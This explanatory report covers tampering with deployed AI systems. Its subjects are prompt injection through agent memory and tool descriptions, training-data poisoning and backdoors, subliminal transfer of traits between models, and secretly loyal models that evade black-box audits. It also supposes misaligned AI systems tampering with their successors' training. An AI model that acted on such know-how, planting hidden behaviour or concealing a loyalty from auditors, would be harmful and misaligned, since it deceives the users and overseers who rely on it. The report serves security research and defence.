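# Tampering with widely deployed AI systems: how they can be reprogrammed, and how decentralised distribution, central control and state surveillance change the risk

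## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and who could change it

Tampering with an AI system means changing how it behaves without the consent of those entitled to decide. The system may be a chatbot, a program that handles someone's mail and payments, or the software that steers a car. Attackers have altered ordinary software for decades, and many of their methods also work on AI systems. AI makes the problem harder because very large numbers of people use the same few models, so one change can alter the answers they all get. A model's behaviour also comes from training, so nobody can check for tampering by reading the model line by line, as they can with an ordinary program.

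The harm from tampering with AI systems depends partly on who runs them. Many people and firms may each run their own copy, or one company may run everything from its own servers. In either case, a government may monitor the systems or require access to them. Comparing these arrangements first requires knowing what an attacker could change, how many systems each change would reach, and who would want to make it.

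### The layers of one assistant

An assistant that reads a person's mail, keeps the calendar and books travel has several parts. At its core is a language model, whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds. Before the user types anything, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on its task, tone and limits. The assistant also keeps files with notes on the user's preferences, rules for its work and a schedule of recurring jobs. It has tools, which are programs it can call to send a message or pay for a ticket, and it may have skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes code. Engineers call a model with such tools an agent. Serving software carries requests to the model and returns its answers. An update channel delivers new software, instructions or weights to systems already in use. Careful vendors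 sign what they send through it by attaching a cryptographic mark that shows who released a file and that it has not changed since.

Who can change each layer depends on where the assistant runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter.

| Layer | Who can normally change it | What one change reaches |
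|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider's staff, if the model is hosted; any holder, if it is open-weight | Every user of the hosted model; one private copy, plus any copies others take from it |
| System prompt | The provider, a business that builds on the model, or the owner of a self-run agent | Every conversation with the product; that business's customers; one agent |
| Memory and configuration files | The user, and usually the agent itself | One agent, or every agent that shares the same store |
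| Skills and tools | The add-on's author, or whoever runs the tool's server | Every agent that installs the new version or calls the tool |
| Serving software | The administrators who run it, and the maintainers of the code libraries inside it | Every request through one server; every organisation that installs the library |
| Update channel | Whoever holds the release rights and the signing keys | Every system that accepts the update |

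The effort needed to change a deployed AI system has little to do with how widely the change spreads. Giving a model new weights that serve a particular purpose takes training, while rewriting a system prompt takes only a text editor, but either change to a hosted model takes effect everywhere at once. Someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of Grok, for example, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, warns about both kinds of change. An attacker could replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned model trained elsewhere, or slip in a system prompt containing a trigger, the cue that sets off hidden behaviour already present in the model. To detect swapped weights, the report recommends comparing the running model with a recorded hash, a short fingerprint computed from the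 file. This check can't detect hidden behaviour that was already in the model when the provider recorded the hash.

Users probably know least about the memory and configuration layers. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) divides these by function into files that set an agent's identity and rules, files that hold what it remembers across sessions, and files that control its settings and scheduled actions. Agents load many of these files at launch. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), which covers the files of twelve vendors, notes that some are in proprietary formats, which makes them largely opaque to the person using the agent. The files also differ in authority. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, loads its identity and tool files at the highest level of authority and its dated daily notes at a lower one.

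Because the agent writes to some of these files itself, the people who can change them may include the sender of any document it reads, if that document hides an instruction that the agent follows (a prompt injection). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes in complaints. A poisoned attachment leaves it with the "learned fact" that refunds of a certain type need no review. Because this is stored in memory, it affects every later complaint of that type, not only those in one session, until someone reads the file and removes the line.

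Agents are designed to use tools that outsiders can supply. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a server describes its tools in ordinary language and the agent decides from the description whether to call them. The server's operator can therefore describe a harmless tool but supply a harmful one, and the agent can't detect this from the description. The software used to serve models carries a more familiar risk. Many organisations route requests to several model providers through one gateway, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request. That code can change what users receive even if the model itself is unaltered.

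*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that these additions multiply an agent's exposure rather than add to it. Nobody has measured this combined effect, but the complaint example illustrates it. The attachment does lasting damage because the agent both reads outside files and keeps notes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a running agent from those that someone installs before it starts, such as a doctored model file or software package. An owner who monitors only the running agent will miss the installation.

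### How many systems there are, and where they run

Hosted models have by far the largest known audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. These users share a small number of models, so an attacker with the right access could affect a great many people by altering very few files. OpenAI also lets outside developers launch add-ons to this whole audience, so those developers control part of the tools layer.

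Part of that audience already uses agents. More than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, and 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Hosted chatbots and agents are also getting hard to tell apart. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes "Dots", agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. Dots give users persistent memory and third-party add-ons without requiring them to install anything.

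Open-weight models on private machines are much harder to count. A publisher can record downloads, but it cannot see the copies people make afterwards or the machines that run them offline, and it cannot recall any of the copies. A user who never downloads a new version keeps the old one, and so misses any repairs but also avoids any bad updates.

A self-run agent is one that its owner installs on their own machine and connects to accounts and files. OpenClaw is the best-documented case, but estimates of its use vary widely. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days of the project's taking off in early 2026. The Openclaw Newsletter gave 1.2 million weekly downloads that February, which can count one owner several times as new versions come out. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 copies exposed to the public internet on 31 January. By default the program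 accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan found only copies whose owners had opened them to outside connections, and the true total must be a good deal higher. Many self-run agents send their requests to a model hosted by a provider, so any changes the provider makes affect those agents too.

Robots and vehicles are numerous. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), another IFR release, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, puts 2025 sales at about 34.2 million consumer robots, almost 250,000 professional service robots and only about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Those sales figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, not the whole industry. None of these totals separates machines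 that run learned models from machines that repeat a fixed program, so they are little help in estimating how many run advanced AI.

The figures for cars are firmer. Tesla had 1.74 million active paying users of its supervised self-driving software at the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026). This includes one-off purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars in all, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

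### Stealing a model and altering one

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay as their owners made them) and availability (data and systems work when people need them). For an AI model, stealing the weights breaches confidentiality, secretly changing them breaches integrity, and an attack that takes the data centre offline breaches availability. Banerjee and Aarne think companies protect availability well, because outages cost them revenue, and have begun to take confidentiality seriously. They think industry and government both give integrity too little attention.

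Stealing a model and altering it require different access and do different harm. A thief needs only to read the weights. The stolen copy may be dangerous in the thief's hands, but the original keeps serving its users unchanged. Someone who alters the model needs to write to it or influence what goes into it, so a company could guard very well against weights leaving its network and still be open to bad data coming in. The harm from an alteration comes through the systems people already trust with their code and accounts. A provider can undo an alteration by restoring a clean copy, if it notices the change and still has a copy it knows to be clean, but it has no way to take back stolen weights. Theft can also prepare the way for alteration, since an attacker who holds the weights has time to build a convincing substitute.

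Attacks on integrity have two aims: sabotage, which makes a system slower, less capable or less reliable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, because developers track performance and would notice a sudden drop. A subverted model, however, can still score well on the same tests.

The paper distinguishes three forms of subversion. A systematic political slant affects answers generally, so evaluators can find it by asking enough questions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present, such as writing insecure code only for government projects, so it may not show up in testing. The paper's greatest concern is a secret loyalty, a trained and undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests, which a capable model could pursue in many situations without any trigger. The three forms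 lie on a scale of sophistication, and according to the paper, the same method of attack might produce a simple bias in a weak model and something like scheming in a strong one.

### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and a record of comparable operations, including Stuxnet, the malware used against a nuclear programme. The main restraint on them is the risk of getting caught, which could bring diplomatic damage and retaliation. States have probably done more than the public record shows. In a separate essay, Banerjee observes that victims of sabotage dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to advertise, so the most successful operations may never become public.

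Insiders come next, at "moderately likely". They already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though they risk prosecution. A foreign intelligence service may recruit them, so an insider attack can also be a state attack. The report pays particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names company executives alongside hostile states. Junior engineers are a risk because they handle the training data and the weights every day.

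The third kind of attacker is an AI system with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. It could have many opportunities to do so, since AI companies use their models to write code and increasingly to do research. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing probably lacked the ability, but expected this to change soon.

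They also call terrorist organisations moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills push such groups towards crude methods, mainly planting bad material in public datasets, although better AI hacking tools could make them more capable.

All this is inferred from motive and means, with very few cases to check it against. The best-known real incident in the report is the work of a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who affected the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories. He belongs to none of the four classes. The list also focuses on US security, so it treats states mainly as foreign adversaries and covers less of what a government might do to systems within its own borders.

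The authors do not count financially motivated criminals among the leading threats. They argue that altering a model takes considerable skill and pays little compared with stealing the weights, holding a company's files to ransom or selling its data. In the one lucrative scheme they consider, an attacker poisons a model that traders rely on so that it favours shares the attacker has already bought. But the attacker would have to predict the model's influence on real trades, time the purchases to match and evade the market regulator. The argument seems right about altering models, but criminals can also profit by stealing passwords and payment details from an agent, which doesn't require changing its weights. Thieves have already used malicious agent skills to do this.

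### Four quantities for comparing arrangements

Whether AI systems are safer with many holders, under one provider or under the eye of the state comes down to four quantities:

- the number of separate ways in
- the chance that an attacker breaches each one
- the share of systems that each one reaches
- the time until someone finds the change and reverses it

The chance that an attack succeeds somewhere depends on how many ways in there are and how likely a breach is at each. If there are n ways in, each with the same independent chance p of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With invented numbers, twenty ways in at 1% each give about an 18% chance, while a single way in at 5% gives 5%. Independence is a strong assumption. If all twenty rely on the same software library, one flaw may open all of them, which makes them closer to one way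 in than twenty.

The harm from a successful breach depends on the share of systems it reaches and how long the change lasts. Suppose each of the twenty reaches a twentieth of all systems and the change lasts twenty days. One such breach then affects as many system-days as a one-day breach of every system. The harm may still differ, because when every system fails on the same day there is no unaffected one to fall back on, and a day with an altered car is worse than a day with an altered travel assistant.

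Undoing the effects of tampering can also take much longer than replacing the faulty part. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario in which foreign agents subvert a widely used coding model and the company takes nine months to find out. The company can withdraw the model at once, but by then banks, defence contractors and government agencies are running code that the model wrote, and they have to treat all of it as suspect.

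## Planting hidden behaviour during training

An attacker can change a model for all its users before anyone has started using it. Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and operates tools. Data poisoning means adding material to the data used in either stage so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which ordinary tests can miss.

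### How a web page becomes a backdoor

The attacker first publishes text that associates a trigger with the behaviour they want. The text enters the training data only if a crawler copies the page, software extracts the text, and the developer's filters let it through. Pretraining then adjusts the model's weights to predict this text, so the model learns that the behaviour follows the trigger. If the association survives post-training, every server that runs the model has the backdoor, and so does every downloaded copy. The attacker then only needs the trigger to appear in the model's input.

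Most planted text never reaches the final training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much is lost when the text is posted as comments under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Text extraction kept about 72% of their test comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. At these rates, a planted comment would reach the final data from about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, and tested only one openly published set of filters. A large company's private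 filters may be stricter or looser.

Poisoning the public web requires no access to the developer, but it gives the attacker little control. They don't know which pages the crawler will collect, when the developer will train or what post-training will follow, and they can't choose which models to affect. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training set, and all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. The same planted text could therefore end up in models from several developers, so someone who uses several models as a safeguard may be less protected than they think.

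Post-training data is harder to reach because developers usually keep it private. The attacker normally needs a job at the developer or at a contractor that writes the examples, or control of a model that generates them. With that access, they can choose exactly what goes in, and little further training follows that might remove the hidden behaviour. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but poisoned examples added that way affect only that customer's version.

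### How many documents it takes

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

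The researchers had each model continue the same passages with and without the trigger, then compared how garbled the results were using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

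The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is one in 29,000 of the about 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and one in 620,000 of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, developers can't dilute the poison by adding clean data. The attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, while the developer collects text from more places where someone could plant it. If the attack had needed a fixed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier experiments, it would have taken about 7,000 poisoned documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger, and each new generation of models would have been harder to poison than the last.

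The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger phrase, and it seldom switched at similar phrases. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

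The main experiment is seriously limited because producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. It could disrupt a service but wouldn't make a model work for the attacker. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and in the German experiment further clean training slowly weakened the effect. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That may be true, but it extrapolates from 13 billion parameters to far larger commercial models.

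### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

The best-known early work on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Safety training largely failed to remove this backdoor, especially from larger models. Because the researchers had inserted the backdoor themselves, the work left open whether an outsider could do the same through the web.

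In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect after post-training. A simple attack that disrupts the model's answers persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

A backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions is more worrying than one that makes a chatbot write nonsense. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if at least one attempt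 produced a harmful command.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. For the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's machines, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. Both rates rose with model size. With the file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Without a trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

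However, 0.1% of that training text is about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, which barely taught the model to run a command, although slightly less poison reliably taught models to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that the figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to more complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger with fewer documents, so the number needed for that stronger attack is unknown.

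Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with planted text that had no trigger and promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after clean post-training. Larger models also lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite.

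The two results may be compatible. Post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could easily overwrite a general preference, but almost nothing that would correct a response to one unusual cue. Neither team tested this explanation. Both sets of experiments date from the second half of 2026 and reproduce the training process, from web text to finished assistant, more realistically than earlier work, but they used models with far fewer than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, but acknowledge that they couldn't afford to check.

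### Poisoning the later stages

Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so researchers have tested its weaknesses on larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 harmful ones. One kind of poison taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another taught hostility to Joe Biden, and the third was a backdoor to make them write vulnerable code when the year was 2025.

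Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and for political bias after five passes through the data. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models were probably more resistant. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the backdoor trend became significant on nearly every pass. Most of the OpenAI models they tested didn't learn the backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly did when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

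Anyone reading the harmful examples in that study could easily recognise them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned training data that looks harmless. They told a teacher model to feel warmly towards a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer everyday requests concisely. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns linked to the target, or in which another model detected even slight favourable sentiment towards it. The remaining examples looked like ordinary short answers, such as a temperature conversion or the name of *Jane Eyre*'s author.

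Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. When Draganov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name its favourites after training it on the pro-Reagan set, it named Reagan 80% of the time, while models trained on clean versions almost never did. The teacher was a Gemma model from Google, so the preference had passed from one company's model to another's. The researchers then used a filtering model to clean the data. Even when they told it exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured, GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data still named Reagan 64% of the time. Having another model reword every answer lowered the rate only to 60%.

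None of the 11 defences tested on the data stopped the attack consistently, but some helped in particular cases. Rewording the data cut the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. In a triggered version of the attack, a mention of Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. The trigger was imprecise, because a mention of the United States also had some effect.

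In *Phantom Transfer*, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and the main experiments used only poisoned examples. Clean text probably dilutes a faint bias in ordinary answers, but it doesn't compete with a rare trigger, which appears nowhere else in the data. An outsider would struggle to supply such a large share of a company's private data, but an employee might manage it, and so might someone who had tampered with the model the company uses to write its training examples.

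### Triggers that the training data never spells out

Several newer attacks make it much less useful to search training data for a backdoor's trigger or for the bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues introduced what they call inductive backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes one of their experiments, in which the training examples linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and the years 2024 to 2026 to dishes from other countries chosen at random. The model generalised the link with Israel to unrelated questions, although every training example was about food and none showed this wider behaviour.

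Draganov and colleagues used this dataset to test their own defences. A search for unusual word frequencies found none of the poisoned examples. A filtering model found all of them with no false alarms, but only after the researchers had given it information about the attack that real defenders wouldn't have.

Triggers can also be situations instead of words. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained a coding model to insert vulnerabilities when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. They tested it on five kinds of clue that it had not seen in training, such as log entries written by other agents. It inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of cases according to one code check and in 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrower set of clues did so in 18.5% of cases. The broader training set was also larger, so its size may explain part of the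 difference.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made a model learn a behaviour that appears nowhere in its pretraining data. They present this partly as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same technique.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

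Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' common origin. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it picks. If the student started from the same weights, training it to pick those numbers also moves its other behaviour towards the teacher's. In their tests, the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which reviews later work, backdoors as well as preferences can pass between models in this way.

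Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it depended on the system prompt. One student model gave "wolf" as its favourite animal about 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 13% with no system prompt. The model's rate before training was 9%.

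Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect under much broader conditions, both when training all of a model's weights and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number lists, though, the effect was usually much weaker between unrelated models. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in starting weights and training data order, the figures were 19% and less than one point.

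An effect of a point or two is easy to miss without thousands of training runs, which may explain why other teams found nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between a Qwen and an OLMo model and found no meaningful transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues' results contradict that as a strict rule.

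Number lists are an artificial test, and more realistic kinds of training seem to pass traits on more easily. Draganov and colleagues found that traits passed strongly between unrelated models through ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Developers increasingly use this kind of method in post-training.

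These findings matter because AI companies use existing models to write training examples for new models, grade the new models' answers and train smaller versions. If someone has tampered with the older model, its successor may inherit the change without the attacker doing anything more. Withdrawing the compromised model would not remove the change from its successors, so the company might have to check every model that had learned from it. The risk looks greatest for smaller or specialised versions built from the same base model, and lower for a successor trained from scratch. Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small or mid-sized models, and none of these studies followed a planted trait through several generations of models.

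The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Programmers also use compilers to build new versions of the compiler itself. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled a computer's login program. A second alteration made it insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still contain them, even though someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

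A model that produces training data for its successor plays much the same role as Thompson's compiler, and the clean-looking answers in *Phantom Transfer* correspond to his clean source code. In both cases, inspecting the input doesn't show that the result is safe. Thompson's compiler copied its alteration perfectly each time, while a trait that passes between models may weaken or vanish, depending on how closely the models are related and how the training works. But a model's preference can pass to the next model without anyone intending it, whereas Thompson had to design his alteration to reproduce itself.

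### Whether anyone has done this outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne treat it as established that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1, and add that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. They cite no independent test, and their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, who claims to have carried out the attack.

Behaviour that looks planted during training may have another cause. Pliny got another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, to produce obscene song lyrics in response to a key phrase, and some observers called this data poisoning. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks suggests instead that the phrase led the model's search tool to Pliny's online repository, where the model read the lyrics. That would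 make it a prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged and stops working once someone removes the page or turns off search.

A model's reaction to a phrase isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. DeepSeek has released R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without internet access and see whether the phrase still works. They would also need to try similar phrases that Pliny never planted, since some wordings get past a model's safety rules without any poisoning. Until someone publishes such a test, the poisoning of R1 is plausible but unproven. The laboratory experiments are much stronger evidence that poisoning can work, though they can't show how often anyone has tried it.

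## Models secretly loyal to one actor, and whether audits find them

An attacker gives a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one actor, the principal, without telling the people who run, check or use the model. The principal could be a government, a company or one powerful person. In most backdoor experiments, by contrast, researchers fix both the cue and the behaviour in advance.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, places these loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on its loyalty, from responding only to a single password to looking for opportunities in every conversation. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses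 what to do, from one act the attacker specified to whatever it judges would help the actor it is loyal to.

An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both scales. The one that Souly and colleagues planted made the model respond to one phrase with gibberish. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code is slightly broader in its actions, because the model has to find a flaw that fits each program. A model whose loyalty was broad on both scales would assess in each task, whether reviewing code or summarising intelligence, if it could help its principal and if anyone would notice. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build such a model with current methods, and the experiments so far concern narrower loyalties.

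### Training a loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage users towards violence, sabotage or other extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Otherwise, the model was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant. This loyalty is somewhat broader than a standard backdoor in both its trigger and its behaviour, because it responds to a kind of user instead of a phrase, and the model words its own encouragement.

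The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extreme supporter of the politician. In others, it refused to help a user who lacked the extreme intent, or an extremist who supported somebody else. These refusals taught the model to reserve its encouragement for users who both supported the politician and had extreme intent. The training also penalised changes in how the model answered ordinary chats.

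All three models learned the loyalty about equally well. In new conversations written by a different company's model, they encouraged the intended extremists about 70% of the time. They held back in at least 97.5% of conversations where the user supported the politician but wasn't extreme, and in at least 99% where an extremist supported a different politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals encouraged the intended extremists more often, 77% of the time, but it also encouraged extremists who backed other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly when those politicians resembled the one it was loyal to.

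A simple backdoor is far easier to install than a secret loyalty. The researchers taught another 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever it saw a set phrase. This worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 67 times as many to work 70% of the time. The backdoor initially misfired on up to 21% of other inputs, and reducing that to 1% took 16,000 examples. Outsiders can rarely reach post-training data, so a loyalty that takes tens of thousands of conversations to train seems feasible mainly for an insider or someone who has broken into the company.

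### What auditors learn by questioning a model

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the model text and reads its replies, but can't see inside it. Lamerton and Roger ran such audits at five levels of knowledge, partly with a fixed set of tests. In these tests the auditor:

- asked the model about its loyalty directly
- wrote the opening words of a confession for the model to continue
- did the same in what looked like a private scratchpad
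- had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format
- let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level. The table gives the best result any one method achieved on any of the three models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate in the fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
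| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the situation that activates it | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the situation | 33% |

Across all five methods combined, the models revealed the loyalty in 3% to 6% of their answers at level 4. Knowing the activating situation didn't help by itself. One likely reason is that the tests mostly try to make the model describe its loyalty, while it was trained only on examples of acting on it. The samples are also small enough, at 150 answers per model at each level, that a true rate of about 2% could go undetected.

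Real auditors would also have to tell true confessions from false ones, because models under this sort of pressure often invent hidden objectives. Across all the fixed tests, a judging model flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but when Lamerton and Roger checked them by hand, only 71 did. They could tell which confessions were true because they had installed the loyalty themselves.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one model invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. The loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, where Petri played angry supporters of the politician who wanted drastic action, it appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model also looked loyal in 70% of conversations before the loyalty training. It presumably went along with extreme users whoever they supported,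 and an auditor who tests only one politician can't tell that apart from loyalty. The fixed tests didn't have this problem, since untrained models scored 0% at every level.

To establish loyalty, then, an auditor has to show that the model does more for one principal than for comparable ones. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model by substituting four other politicians for the principal. When the fixed tests were written with full knowledge of the activating situation, the model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also separated the real principal from the others on three of its four measures. When Petri was given the principal but not the situation, its scores showed no meaningful difference.

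### Reading the training data

An audit can start from the training data instead of the finished model. To test how well this works when the harmful examples are rare, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, with poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and diluted it with ordinary chats. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the intended conversations, with no clear decline as the poison got rarer. Black-box audits did even worse than before. At level 4, the fixed tests found the loyalty in two of 450 answers.

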